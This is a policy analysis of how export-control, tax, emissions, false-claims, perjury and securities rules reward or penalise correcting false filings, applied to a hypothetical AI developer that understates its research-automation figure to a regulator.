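### What the penalty for silence adds

Before BIS changed its guidelines, a company that found a significant violation and kept quiet lost only the credit for disclosing it. The guidelines stated that failing to disclose was not concealment. BIS deleted that statement and began treating a "deliberate decision" not to disclose a significant apparent violation as an aggravating factor.

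BIS can now increase the penalty because of the company's silence, or bring charges where it might otherwise have sent only a warning letter. It can also count the silence against the company when assessing its compliance programme. BIS argues that silence can add to the harm, because the government cannot limit damage it doesn't know about. An AI developer's silence about an understated automation figure can add to the harm in the same way if officials are still using the figure.

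If disclosure halves the penalty and silence carries no surcharge, disclosing is cheaper only when the chance of detection is above 50%. If BIS also doubles the penalty for silence, the threshold falls to 25%. BIS can do this for an ordinary violation because the legal maximum is at least twice the value of the goods. For an egregious violation, it may already start at the maximum and be unable to add a surcharge. The surcharge may therefore have the least effect on the worst violations, unless the regulator keeps its usual penalties well below the legal limit.

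Silence might also help to make a violation egregious, but the guidelines are inconsistent. They give substantial weight to Factors A to D in that decision and describe Factor D as "individual characteristics". Since 2024, however, Factor D has been the failure to disclose, and BIS apparently forgot to update the description. In the GlobalFoundries example, an egregious classification nearly triples the penalty ceiling for a company that stays silent.

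### Proving that a company chose silence

BIS has to show that the company uncovered a significant apparent violation and then chose not to disclose it. The discovery is easier to prove, for example with a dated audit report or an employee's testimony. An "apparent violation" includes a possible one, so a company can't defend itself just by claiming it was never certain a violation had occurred.

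The choice not to disclose is harder to prove, because few companies write down that they have decided to hide something. Lawyers may spend a year on the matter while the company says it is still investigating, and the government usually can't read their advice. BIS sets no date after which it treats delay as a decision not to disclose.

When BIS assesses a company's awareness of a violation, it looks mainly at what supervisors, managers and senior officers knew, so a warning from Larkfield's junior analyst might not be enough to show that the company was aware. But BIS also considers whether the company arranged its business to keep managers from finding out.

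An AI regulator would have an advantage here, because developers file every quarter. If Larkfield's managers read the re-rating and then approve another filing of 8%, that is strong evidence that they decided to keep the figure. The regulator could also require each filing to list any internal estimate that differs from a figure already filed. Larkfield would then have to reveal the re-rating or leave it off the list, and an omission would be easier to prove than a motive.

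Another option is to presume that silence is deliberate if a company has a written finding and sends no notice within, say, 30 days. The presumption would need an exception for companies that reject an estimate for good reasons, though recording those reasons would take them some time. Neither measure would catch a company that avoids looking for errors, so the regulator would still need to require checks.

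### Whether more companies came forward

Disclosures of potentially serious violations rose by nearly 80% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, while the total number of disclosures stayed about the same. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) takes these figures from a speech by Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS. BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reports a smaller rise of nearly 30% in significant disclosures from the 12 months before the agency announced its new policies to the 12 months after. BIS announced those policies in several memos from 2022 to 2024, and the release doesn't specify which announcement date it used.

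The penalty for silence can explain only part of the 80% rise. BIS announced the penalty in April 2023, more than halfway through the fiscal year, which began in October 2022. The government had also imposed strict controls on exports to Russia and Belarus in 2022, which probably gave companies more violations to disclose.

Labels may also have changed, because BIS had introduced the fast track for minor violations in June 2022. Suppose companies make 100 disclosures a year and the number labelled serious rises from 20 to 36. Relabelling 16 disclosures would produce that 80% increase without revealing any extra violations. The steady total fits relabelling, but it also fits a real rise in serious disclosures and a fall in minor ones. Nobody knows how many serious violations companies kept hidden, so the figures can't show whether companies disclosed a larger share of them.

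### Settlements with and without disclosure

Penalties in published settlements vary widely. BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* confirms a $1 million penalty for the maker of thermal cameras, and BIS (2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million for Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The figures for Exyte, a German company, come from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, and those for the hard-drive maker Seagate from *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026), a review of four BIS cases.

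| Company | Disclosed? | Violations | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Yes | 74 | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Teledyne FLIR | Yes | 19 | n/a | $1 million | n/a |
| Exyte | Yes | 13 | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
| Seagate | No | 429 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials | No | 56 | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

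Disclosure does not explain the whole gap between GlobalFoundries' $500,000 penalty and Applied Materials' $252 million penalty, because the companies' conduct also differed. GlobalFoundries made a data-entry error. Applied Materials received a letter from BIS requiring a licence for sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and by Long's account an executive told staff the next day to go "into hyper drive" on South Korea. The company then partly built machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and shipped them to SMIC without a licence. Seagate kept supplying Huawei for eight months after an equipment supplier warned it in writing that it needed a licence. Companies that knowingly break the rules are probably less likely to report themselves, so silent companies would tend to pay more even if BIS gave no credit for disclosure.

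The Exyte case complicates the argument that disclosure lowers penalties, because Exyte disclosed its violations and still paid a larger share of the goods' value than Seagate, which did not disclose. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary allegedly knew that the goods were going to an SMIC company on the Entity List but didn't realise that transfers within China needed a licence. The base penalty for a non-egregious disclosed violation is capped at half the value of the goods, and Exyte's penalty was slightly higher. BIS must therefore have treated the case as egregious, raised the penalty because of other factors, or departed from its guidelines.

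Troutman Pepper Locke notes that nearly all past disclosures have ended in a warning or no action. Published settlements are the exceptions, so they make disclosure look more expensive than it usually is.

### Understated shares and false statements

The Teledyne FLIR case most resembles a developer understating an automation figure, because FLIR understated a percentage. A foreign-made camera exported to China needed a US licence if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value. FLIR, which Teledyne later bought, undervalued the American parts, for instance by counting only the sensor instead of the whole camera kit. It therefore wrongly concluded that it needed no licence.

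In a separate project, FLIR and a Chinese drone manufacturer agreed a fee designed partly to keep the American share of a drone camera below 25%. If a $1,000 camera contains $300 of American parts, raising its price to $1,250 lowers the American share from 30% to 24% without changing the camera. Larkfield could similarly lower its automation share by adding many small human tasks to the total.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) reports that the company disclosed all 19 violations. The $1 million settlement covered mistaken valuations, deliberate evasion, missing records and eight shipments to a restricted address, so it doesn't show how much of the penalty was for the manipulated percentage. The settlement came about eight years after FLIR discovered the valuation problem in 2018. An AI regulator would need to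 accept a corrected figure long before settling the penalty.

In a 2021 settlement, FLIR paid $307,922 over misrepresentations to BIS and other agencies. BIS (2021) called the violation egregious even though the company had disclosed it. Disclosure can reduce the penalty for a false statement, but the agency may still treat the statement as a serious offence.

BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* also requires exporters to notify the agency immediately if they learn of a change in a material fact they have reported. A company could argue that a figure that was wrong from the start has not "changed", so an AI law should cover original errors explicitly. The same regulations don't deny disclosure credit just because the company already had a duty to report, so they avoid the conflict that an AI regulator would create by copying the Justice Department's definition.

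BIS has a stricter rule for violations of its antiboycott regulations, which limit how companies may cooperate with foreign boycotts. If a mandatory report reveals a violation, BIS treats the report as information from another source. The company then loses its credit if BIS opens an inquiry before a separate voluntary disclosure arrives. Under a similar rule, Larkfield would risk losing credit if it reported 20% for the third quarter and explained the earlier figures later, because the jump from 8% could prompt an inquiry. It would therefore have a reason to send the corrections before the third-quarter report.

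### Other agencies and changes since 2024

The Treasury's sanctions office gives similar credit. BIS (2016) aligned its guidelines with the Treasury's, but the two now differ slightly. When a company discloses an egregious case, the Treasury sets the base penalty at half the legal maximum, according to JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement*, whereas BIS can choose any amount up to half. The State Department, which controls arms exports, also counts a failure to report against a company under 22 CFR 127.12. It allows 60 days after the first notice for a full disclosure, while BIS allows 180.

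As of August 2026, BIS had not changed its penalty guidelines since September 2024, but enforcement may be getting tougher. Troutman Pepper Locke report that the Trump administration wants BIS to bring more cases, although the agency has lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff. They suggest that companies may prefer to handle violations internally rather than disclose them if BIS penalises disclosures more aggressively. A new AI regulator would risk discouraging disclosure in the same way with its first few cases, because developers would have no record of lenient outcomes to weigh against a single large fine.

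## Rules for amending a filing already made: tax, emissions, public money and accounts

EPA, the Justice Department and BIS give credit for disclosing many kinds of violation, including false filings. Other rules deal specifically with Larkfield's problem, a wrong statement already on record with the government. They differ mainly in whether the filer must correct the statement, how long it has to do so, and how much it saves by correcting it.

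| Rule | What triggers a correction | Time limit | What the filer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US qualified amended return | The taxpayer chooses to amend | Before the tax authority contacts the taxpayer about the return, or another cut-off event | No accuracy penalty on the tax it adds, unless the original was fraudulent |
| UK tax penalties | The taxpayer discloses an error | None, but the terms are better before the taxpayer has reason to expect discovery | Up to 100% off for carelessness and about 70% off for deliberate errors, or 50% off if prompted |
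| US greenhouse gas reports | The company discovers a substantive error, or EPA points one out | 45 days, with extensions | No discount, but it avoids a further violation |
| False Claims Act | The company obtains information about its own violation | 30 days, and before legal action starts or the company knows of an investigation | A court may reduce damages from three times the government's loss to no less than twice |
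| Federal perjury law, 18 USC 1623(d) | A witness admits that a statement was false | During the same proceeding, before the lie has had a substantial effect or exposure is evident (most courts require both) | Prosecutors cannot bring charges under that section |

### Amending a US tax return

A US taxpayer who carelessly pays too little normally owes a penalty of 20% of the missing tax. The taxpayer can avoid the penalty by filing a "qualified amended return" in time. The regulation, eCFR's *§ 1.6664-2 Underpayment*, calculates the missing tax as:

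underpayment = W − (X + Y − Z)

W is the tax the taxpayer owed, and X is the tax shown on the return. Y covers other amounts the government had already assessed or collected, and Z covers rebates. In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer owed $25,500 but reported $18,000, and Y and Z were zero. The underpayment is $7,500, so a 20% penalty would be $1,500. If the taxpayer reports the extra $7,500 on a qualified amended return, X rises to $25,500 and the underpayment falls to zero. The taxpayer still owes the tax and interest, but not the penalty.

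Taxpayers can work out this benefit before they come forward, which companies dealing with BIS or the Justice Department often can't do. But extra tax that relates to a fraudulent position doesn't count towards X, so someone who lied on the original return gains nothing under this rule.

The amended return must reach the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) before the IRS first contacts the taxpayer about examining the original. Some other events also end the chance to earn the credit, even if the taxpayer has heard nothing. In another of the regulation's examples, the IRS orders a credit card company in November 2003 to identify customers who used certain offshore accounts. One customer amends his 2002 return the following May, before the IRS has contacted him, but too late to earn the credit. He never had a chance to earn it for his 2003 return, because the order concerned the same type of activity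 and the IRS issued it before the 2003 tax year ended.

The IRS added several of these cut-offs in 2005, in *TD 9186*. It wanted to "discourage the wait-and-see approach of some taxpayers", according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *Revenue Procedure 2022-39 and Special Penalty Avoidance Rules for Large Entities*.

An AI regulator could easily copy the basic test, because the date of a letter is much easier to establish than an "imminent threat" of discovery. The wider cut-offs would work badly in an industry with so few companies. If the regulator asked every developer how it counts work done by AI agents, a similar rule could end the credit for all of them on the same day. A safer rule would end the credit only for the developer and filing named in a letter.

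The IRS audits some large companies almost continuously, so they would rarely have time to amend a return before it contacted them. Revenue Procedure 2022-39 gives eligible companies 30 days to disclose errors after the IRS asks for such disclosures in an audit. AI developers that are audited every year may need a similar window, although a company that knows it will get another 30 days has less reason to disclose earlier.

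### Resubmitting emissions reports

EPA's greenhouse gas reporting rule does not reduce penalties for companies that correct a report. Under 40 CFR 98.3(h), a company that discovers a substantive error must submit a revised report within 45 days. If EPA finds the error first, the company has 45 days from EPA's notice to correct it or show that the report was right. A company that asks before the deadline automatically gets 30 more days, and it can get further time by showing a need for it.

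A substantive error is one that affects the quantity of emissions reported or prevents EPA from checking the data. A company must file a new report for any such error, whether it was a typing mistake or a lie, and whether the reported figure was too high or too low.

This approach works well for emissions because the rules also tell companies how to calculate them. A plant that burns natural gas can multiply the energy in the gas by a standard factor of about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu). If it burned 100,000 million Btu, it emitted about 5,300 tonnes. If somebody had misread the meter as 80,000, the plant would have reported about 4,240 tonnes, and nobody could reasonably argue that both figures were right.

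The duty to resubmit doesn't remove liability for the original error, and EPA can treat a failure to resubmit as another violation. The company may still be able to reduce the penalty under EPA's Audit Policy, but only if it discloses the error within 21 days. It could therefore meet the 45-day deadline for the new report and still miss the deadline for the reduced penalty. An AI law should avoid giving developers two deadlines for the same error.

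In 2025, EPA proposed ending this reporting for most of the industries it covers. The correction rule is still a useful model because it separates the duty to fix a number from any decision about blame. Under a similar rule, Larkfield would have to replace 8% with 20% within 45 days, even if finding out what the executive knew took another year.

### False claims and false testimony

The False Claims Act covers companies that knowingly submit false claims for federal money or avoid paying money they owe the government. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not ordinary carelessness. A company that violates the Act normally owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Under 31 USC 3729(a)(2), a court may reduce the damages to no less than twice the loss if the company gives investigators everything it knows within 30 days of first obtaining the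 information and then cooperates fully.

If a company overcharged the government by $1 million, early disclosure could reduce the damages from $3 million to $2 million. On damages alone, disclosure costs less than silence only if the company thinks its chance of detection is above two-thirds. The reduction is at the court's discretion. The Justice Department can settle for a lower amount, but that makes the benefit harder to predict.

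Larkfield would face this Act only if its figure affected federal money, for example if a government contract depended on it. The one-third discount would be a poor model for automation filings, which officials can rarely check without the company's help. Like the Justice Department's promptness test, the 30-day limit could run out before the board hears about an executive's lie. An AI regulator could instead start the period when the company's board or compliance staff learn of the error, provided employees have a duty to tell them promptly.

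Perjury law offers a larger reward on narrower terms. Under 18 USC 1623(d), a witness who lies in a federal court or grand jury proceeding can avoid prosecution under that section by admitting, in the same continuous proceeding, that the statement was false. The admission must also come before the lie has substantially affected the proceeding "or" before it has become evident that the lie has been or will be exposed.

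Most federal appeals courts have read that "or" as "and", so the witness must meet both conditions. The Eighth Circuit, in *United States v. Smith* (1994), read it literally and required only one. Prosecutors may also be able to use the general perjury statute, 18 USC 1621, which has no such defence. The Third Circuit allowed this in *United States v. Sherman* (1998). A witness who meets the terms of one law can therefore still be charged under another. Similarly, a developer could correct its figure with an AI regulator and still face prosecution.

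A developer would usually fail a test that required its false statement not to have affected anything yet, because officials may use a quarterly figure as soon as they receive it. Once they had, the developer would have no reason to admit the error, although the government would still want the right number. An AI regulator should still copy the requirement to admit that the old statement was false. Larkfield would then earn no credit for reporting 20% in the third quarter without correcting the two earlier filings.

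### The UK penalty scale

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has the most detailed penalty scale of these regulators. Under *Finance Act 2007, Schedule 24* (2007), an error is careless if the taxpayer failed to take reasonable care. It is "deliberate and concealed" if the taxpayer made it deliberately and took steps to hide it, such as submitting false evidence. A taxpayer who took reasonable care owes no penalty, but if they later discover the error and don't take reasonable steps to tell HMRC, it is treated as careless.

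Each penalty is a percentage of the tax at stake. IBTimes UK's *One Tax Return Mistake Could Trigger Hefty HMRC Fines Under New Rules* lists which of the Schedule's percentages applies to each category. The table covers domestic errors only, and some offshore errors carry penalties of up to 200%.

| Error | No disclosure | Lowest rate if prompted | Lowest rate if unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30% | 15% | 0% |
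| Deliberate, not concealed | 70% | 35% | 20% |
| Deliberate and concealed | 100% | 50% | 30% |

A disclosure is unprompted if the taxpayer has no reason to believe that HMRC has discovered the error or is about to. To earn a reduction, the taxpayer must tell HMRC about the error, help it work out the amount, and give it access to the records. HMRC sets the penalty between the minimum and full rates based on the quality of the disclosure, including its timing.

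An automation figure involves no tax, so suppose an AI regulator uses $1 million instead. Larkfield would then face these penalties for different versions of the 8% error:

| What happened at Larkfield | Larkfield corrects, unprompted | Larkfield corrects, prompted | The regulator finds the error and Larkfield gives no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula left out one team, despite reasonable checks | $0 | $0 if it had only just found the error | $0, or $300,000 if it had known and kept quiet |
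| Managers ignored the junior analyst's evidence | $0 to $300,000 | $150,000 to $300,000 | $300,000 |
| An executive asked for a stricter rating to get a lower figure | $200,000 to $700,000 | $350,000 to $700,000 | $700,000 |
| The executive also had staff create false records to support it | $300,000 to $1 million | $500,000 to $1 million | $1 million |

If the chance of detection is 20%, staying silent about the ignored evidence costs Larkfield $60,000 on average, while a good unprompted correction could cost nothing. Staying silent about the executive's stricter rating costs $140,000 on average, but correcting costs at least $200,000. For false records, the figures are $200,000 and at least $300,000. The scale therefore gives careless companies a good reason to come forward but gives dishonest ones too little at this chance of detection.

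The discount for prompted corrections makes silence even cheaper, much like the Justice Department's credit for cooperating after detection. If Larkfield says nothing about the stricter rating unless the regulator sends a letter, and then cooperates fully, it pays only 0.2 × $350,000 = $70,000 on average. Correcting unprompted would then be cheaper only if Larkfield put its chance of getting a letter above 57%, compared with 29% without the discount.

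The minimum penalties for deliberate errors are easier to defend than the prompted discount, because a larger credit can encourage lying. Even so, $200,000 is small for a company of Larkfield's size.

The scale is less suitable for measuring the harm from delay. If an error only causes someone to declare tax late, Schedule 24 treats 5% of that tax for each year of delay as the amount at stake. For $1 million of tax declared six months late, that amount is $25,000 and the full penalty for carelessness is $7,500. Such a small penalty may be reasonable for late tax, because the government can charge interest. But an automation figure can lose most of its usefulness in six months, so an AI regulator that copied this rule would set the lowest penalties for what may be the main harm.

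### Making silence a deliberate error

The UK plans to penalise taxpayers more heavily from April 2028 if they don't disclose errors in their filings. HMRC published draft legislation in July 2026 on its page *Modernising the correction of errors* (2026), and in its October Budget the government confirmed the new duty to correct errors, according to Travers Smith's *Tax* (2026). Advisers currently disagree about whether taxpayers must correct an error they discover after filing, according to Mondaq's *The New UK Duty To Correct Tax Errors*.

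HMRC's draft clause, *Correction of errors*, would require taxpayers who become aware of an error to take reasonable steps to correct it. If they didn't, HMRC would treat the error as deliberate, even if it began as an honest mistake. Larkfield's full penalty for knowingly staying silent about its faulty formula would rise from $300,000 to $700,000. At a 20% chance of detection, the average cost of silence would rise from $60,000 to $140,000, while correcting the error would still cost nothing.

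This is close to the surcharge the theory supports. It also avoids the Justice Department's problem with voluntariness, since the discounts for disclosure don't depend on whether the taxpayer already had a duty to disclose. But the change does little about deliberately false returns, because the error already counts as deliberate and hiding it for another year doesn't move it into a higher category.

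The draft doesn't define when a taxpayer becomes aware of an error, although HMRC's explanatory note, *Clause 1* (2026), says it does. *Consultation on draft legislation* (2026), by LITRG, a group that represents taxpayers on low incomes, points out this mistake and argues that HMRC should have to prove that a taxpayer was aware of an error. LITRG also notes that the draft sets no deadline for correcting an error after discovery, so HMRC might penalise people who are still working out how to correct a return.

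For a company, it also matters whose awareness counts. Waterson, Cummings and Hartland, in *The new duty to correct tax return errors*, ask whether the knowledge of advisers, or of employees with no direct responsibility for tax, could trigger the duty. On the broadest reading, Larkfield became aware of its error when the junior analyst saw the evidence in the spring. An AI law should specify which employees count and how quickly others must pass on what they find. Otherwise, whenever a correction is late, companies and regulators will argue about when the company became aware of the error.

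The draft would also let HMRC send a correction notice if it has reason to suspect an error. The notice would specify the suspected error, or the kind of error, and require the taxpayer to correct it or explain by a deadline why the document is right. A similar power would be useful to an AI regulator. If Larkfield told customers that AI did most of its research but reported 8% to the government, the regulator could ask it to correct or explain the figure without first proving either statement false.

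Under HMRC's version, however, a careless taxpayer who receives their first notice in six years and fixes the error on time would pay no penalty. Someone who came forward without a notice could avoid a penalty only if HMRC judged the disclosure good enough for the full reduction. A taxpayer who expected a notice might therefore do better to wait, provided HMRC couldn't prove they already knew about the error.

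Financial News' *Draft HMRC rules would treat known tax errors left unfixed as deliberate* (2026) reports that the government intends to remove careless-error penalties for unprompted disclosures too. That would solve the problem, but the draft clauses published in July contain only the exemption for people who respond to a notice. LITRG wants a guaranteed zero penalty for careless errors that taxpayers correct voluntarily, partly because people may not know whether HMRC will consider an error careless. An AI developer would have the same doubt about an error in a new and disputed metric.

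Lower penalties can't help much if filers don't know they have made an error. HMRC estimates that 31% of Self Assessment returns contain errors that leave tax undeclared, according to Financial News. More than 12 million people file each year, which suggests at least 3.7 million wrong returns. Taxpayers made about 180,000 amendments that increased their tax for the year ending April 2024, or roughly one for every 20 wrong returns. This ratio is rough, because the two figures may cover different years and some people may amend twice. It still supports requiring AI developers to check their figures as well as rewarding them for corrections.

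### How listed companies restate their accounts

Outsiders use company accounts to judge trends, as they do automation figures, which makes accounts a closer match than tax returns in that respect. US accounting rules also already distinguish several kinds of error that an AI regulator would have to tell apart.

Under the accounting standard ASC 250, an error is a mathematical mistake, a misuse of accounting rules, or an oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the company prepared its accounts. The company corrects a material error by restating the earlier figures. If it changes its accounting method, it normally recalculates the earlier figures under the new method, without treating the old ones as errors. If new information changes an estimate, the company applies the new estimate only from then on.

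Larkfield's faulty formula would be an error under these rules, and a new guide for rating tasks would resemble a change of method. Better logs might count as new information, in which case accounting rules would let Larkfield report 20% from the third quarter and leave the earlier 8% in place. An AI regulator shouldn't allow this, because the reports would show a jump in automation that never happened. The regulator should ask for recalculated figures in all three cases and use the cause only to decide the penalty.

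Restatement also has two stages. Once a company's board or an authorised officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on published accounts because of an error, the company must announce this on Form 8-K within four business days. The corrected accounts can follow later. Larkfield could likewise withdraw its 8% figure within days and send the new one when the re-rating is complete. Officials would have no valid figure for a few weeks, but they would know not to use the old one.

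Companies can correct less serious errors by revising the old figures in their next regular report, without a separate warning to investors. A company therefore has an incentive to call an error minor. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in a 1999 bulletin against relying only on a size threshold such as 5%. A small error can be material if it hides a change in a trend or turns a loss into a profit. An AI regulator should add a similar test to any threshold in percentage points. An understatement of one point may matter if it hides the quarter in which automation began to accelerate.

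Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of figures the company later restated, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule covers both full restatements and less prominent revisions, so executives can't keep the money by calling a correction a revision. It may still give them a reason to deny that an error exists.

### Whether the SEC rewards companies that cooperate

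In *SEC Enforcement: Does Forthright Disclosure and Cooperation Really Matter?* (2012), Rebecca Files compared companies that had restated their accounts to see whether forthright disclosure and cooperation affected their chance of an SEC sanction and the money they paid. Cooperative companies were more likely to be sanctioned, but the SEC appeared to reward them with smaller monetary penalties. Files suggests that cooperation may increase the chance of a sanction because it helps the SEC build its case.

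Cooperation can reduce the penalty but make a sanction more likely, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that cooperating cuts the penalty a company would face if sanctioned from $10 million to $6 million but raises its chance of a sanction from 10% to 20%. Its expected penalty rises from $1 million to $1.2 million. A developer that explains its wrong figure in detail might take the same risk, because its analysis could provide evidence of carelessness or intent.

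The study can't show that cooperation caused the extra sanctions. Companies with worse accounting problems may cooperate more because they expect trouble, and the SEC would probably pursue many of them anyway. The restatements came before the SEC expanded its cooperation programme in 2010, so it may treat companies differently now. Every company in the study had restated its accounts, so the results can't show how restating compares with hiding the error.

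Still, the finding is a good reason to set the penalty for an ordinary correction in advance. If the law guaranteed Larkfield a zero penalty for correcting a clerical error, explaining the error well could not increase the fine. A discount that officials calculate only after deciding whether to bring a case gives a company much less protection.

### Correcting a figure that nobody agrees how to measure

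The definition of an error is the hardest part of these rules to transfer. Tax law determines how much somebody owes, and accounting standards determine how to record a sale. People dispute difficult cases, but there is usually a right answer. Research automation has no such standard, so two competent teams at Larkfield could rate the same tasks, get 8% and 20%, and both have a reasonable case.

Tax advisers already worry about this problem in borderline cases under the UK draft. Mondaq notes that the draft doesn't define an error or make clear whether a new court decision could make a taxpayer aware of an error in an old return. LITRG wants the duty not to apply if there is reasonable doubt about the correct tax position. That exception would cover a minority of tax cases, but it could excuse almost every understatement in automation figures.

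One solution is to make each developer file its measurement method along with its first figure. The method would specify what counts as a task, what counts as high-level supervision, and who rates the work. An error would then be a figure that the filed method doesn't support. Larkfield would have to correct its figure if its formula left out a team that the method included. If Larkfield adopted a broader rating guide, it would recalculate its old figures without a penalty, as a listed company does after changing its accounting method.

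This would let the regulator enforce accuracy before the industry agrees on a common measure. But a developer could choose a flattering method and follow it perfectly. The regulator would need to reject methods that leave out obvious kinds of AI work, and it would still struggle to compare companies.

The lack of a standard also affects the size of the penalty. HMRC multiplies its percentages by unpaid tax, and a court applying the False Claims Act multiplies the government's loss. A regulator could charge by the size of the understatement. At $50,000 per percentage point, for example, Larkfield's 12-point error would carry a base penalty of $600,000 per filing. This would penalise large errors more heavily than a fixed amount does. But every dispute about method would also become a dispute about the fine, and developers would have a reason to favour whichever definition made the gap smallest.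 A fixed amount with a few broad size bands would probably cause fewer disputes.

A correction rule for automation figures should also cover overstatements, which the UK tax duty generally leaves out because they don't cost the government money. Suppose Larkfield's true share rises from 8% to 20%, but the company mistakenly reports 20% in both quarters. The government would miss the acceleration. The greenhouse gas rule is a better model because it requires companies to correct errors in either direction.

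## Stopping companies from timing their corrections

So far Larkfield has had to choose between correcting its figure today and never correcting it. A real company could also use strategic late correction, where it leaves the 8% in place while the low figure is useful, watches for signs that the government is about to find the error, and corrects it just in time to earn the credit.

The argument that a self-disclosure credit encourages companies to delay corrections has four premises: the understatement benefits the company for as long as it stands, the government is unlikely to find it in any one month, the company can tell when detection is near, and the credit is still available at that point. If all four hold, a company that knows about an error benefits more from correcting it later than now. This holds even if the error began as an honest mistake, because the company only has to discover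 it and keep quiet.

### What a month's delay costs

Suppose the penalty is $1 million, the credit is 75%, the government has a 3% chance of finding the error each month, and the low figure is worth $100,000 a month to Larkfield. Correcting today costs $250,000. If Larkfield plans to correct in a month's time, it has a 3% chance of paying the full penalty first and a 97% chance of still paying $250,000:

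0.03 × $1,000,000 + 0.97 × $250,000 = $272,500

Waiting adds $22,500 to the expected penalty but brings in $100,000, so Larkfield waits, and the calculation is the same the next month. If Larkfield waits eight months, it ends up about $559,000 better off on average than if it had corrected at once.

The cost of delaying a correction by a month is the monthly chance of detection × the credit × the penalty, because a company that gets caught loses its credit. A more generous credit therefore makes waiting slightly more expensive. A month's delay would cost $30,000 with a full waiver, or $52,500 with the 75% credit if the penalty for silence were doubled. Neither change is enough to stop Larkfield from waiting while the chance of detection is only 3% a month. With the ordinary 75% credit, Larkfield would stop waiting only if that chance rose above about 13%.

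Now suppose the credit falls by ten percentage points a month. After one month Larkfield would pay $350,000 for a correction, and its expected penalty would be:

0.03 × $1,000,000 + 0.97 × $350,000 = $369,500

Waiting now adds $119,500, which is more than the $100,000 gain, so correcting today is cheaper.

The falling credit has a weakness that a month-by-month comparison doesn't show. After eight months Larkfield has no credit left to lose, so further delay costs it nothing, and the low figure is still worth $100,000 a month. Larkfield loses money by waiting for any period up to eight months, but if it expects the figure to stay useful for nine months or longer, it does better to let the credit run out and keep waiting. A falling credit therefore prevents short delays, but it prevents long ones only if the gain ends or the penalty keeps growing.

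### Whether AI developers fit the argument

The most doubtful premise is the $100,000 gain, which is an invented number. A developer that wants a high figure for its marketing would correct an understatement immediately. But the gain doesn't have to be large for waiting to be profitable. At a 3% chance of detection, the low figure only has to be worth more than $22,500 a month, or $270,000 a year, which is about 0.05% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold.

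The gain may also depend on a single event, such as a vote on a bill to regulate automated research. A company that wanted the bill to fail could wait until the week after the vote to correct its figure, too late for legislators to use it.

The chance of detection depends on the regulator. A 3% monthly chance amounts to 31% over a year, which may be too high for figures that outsiders can hardly check. But a regulator with only a few developers to watch could do much better. If it examined a random third of filings each month and recognised half of the errors in them, the monthly chance would be about 17%. Waiting would then cost Larkfield an extra $125,000, so it would correct today.

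Companies can foresee some kinds of detection. They know when an audit is due, they receive letters asking for information, and they often hear an employee's complaint before the government does. A leak or a secret whistleblower may come without warning, but a company doesn't need perfect foresight to time its correction, because the 3% in the calculation already covers such surprises.

Lawmakers can decide whether a company that delays a correction still earns credit. Under the US and UK tax rules, a taxpayer who has known about an error for years can still earn some credit. EPA's 21-day deadline rules this out if EPA can establish when the company discovered the violation.

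### Tax evaders who wait for a warning

The closest evidence is about people who hide money abroad. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) models taxpayers who decide whether to evade before they know how likely they are to be caught. They later learn whether the chance is high or low, for example because a bank employee has sold customer data to the government, and can then come forward for a smaller fine. Some evade, wait, and come forward only if they learn they are likely to be caught.

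Suppose a taxpayer hides $100 of tax and would pay $200 if caught. There is a 30% chance of a leak, and the chance of getting caught is 60% after a leak and 10% otherwise. Without a disclosure programme, the taxpayer expects to pay $50. Now suppose the government lets people who come forward pay only the unpaid tax. After a leak, the taxpayer comes forward and pays $100 instead of an expected $120. This lowers the average cost of evasion from $50 to $44, so more people will try it.

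Langenmayr still concludes that a government seeking revenue should offer disclosure if it saves enough investigative work. In her survey of German tax offices, about 60% of respondents said a disclosure made a case significantly easier, and two-thirds of those who estimated the working time saved put it above 80%. She also finds that the fine after disclosure should be higher when the chance of detection could rise by a larger amount.

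A German case shows how strongly people respond to a warning. In February 2010 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia bought data on German-owned accounts in Switzerland, and the media covered the purchase widely. Germans made 28,329 voluntary disclosures of tax evasion that year, about 18,100 more than the average for 2006 to 2009 (Langenmayr extrapolated the earlier numbers from two states). They could have come forward at any time and paid back taxes and 6% interest, with no further fine, but the data purchase raised their chance of getting caught.

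To test whether disclosure programmes increase evasion, Langenmayr studied the offshore programme that the United States opened in March 2009. She could not observe evasion directly, so her proxy was the money that US residents held in offshore banking centres such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey. She compared it with a weighted mix of other countries, mostly Canada, whose offshore holdings had followed a similar path before 2009. After the programme opened, US holdings fell less than the comparison group's. She rarely found a gap as large when she repeated the comparison for countries that had opened no such programme.

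The result fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Some of the money belonged to companies, and some may have been taxed properly. The financial crisis and a campaign against tax havens were also moving money at the time, and the European debt crisis may explain part of the comparison group's fall in 2010. Langenmayr doesn't estimate how much extra evasion the programme caused, so a regulator can use her study to judge the direction of the effect but not its size.

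### Quiet corrections and repeated amnesties

About 15,000 people used the 2009 programme and about 18,000 used its successor in 2011. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) used US tax records to estimate that enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth roughly $100 billion. Most of these people started reporting their accounts outside the programmes and never admitted that they had broken the rules before.

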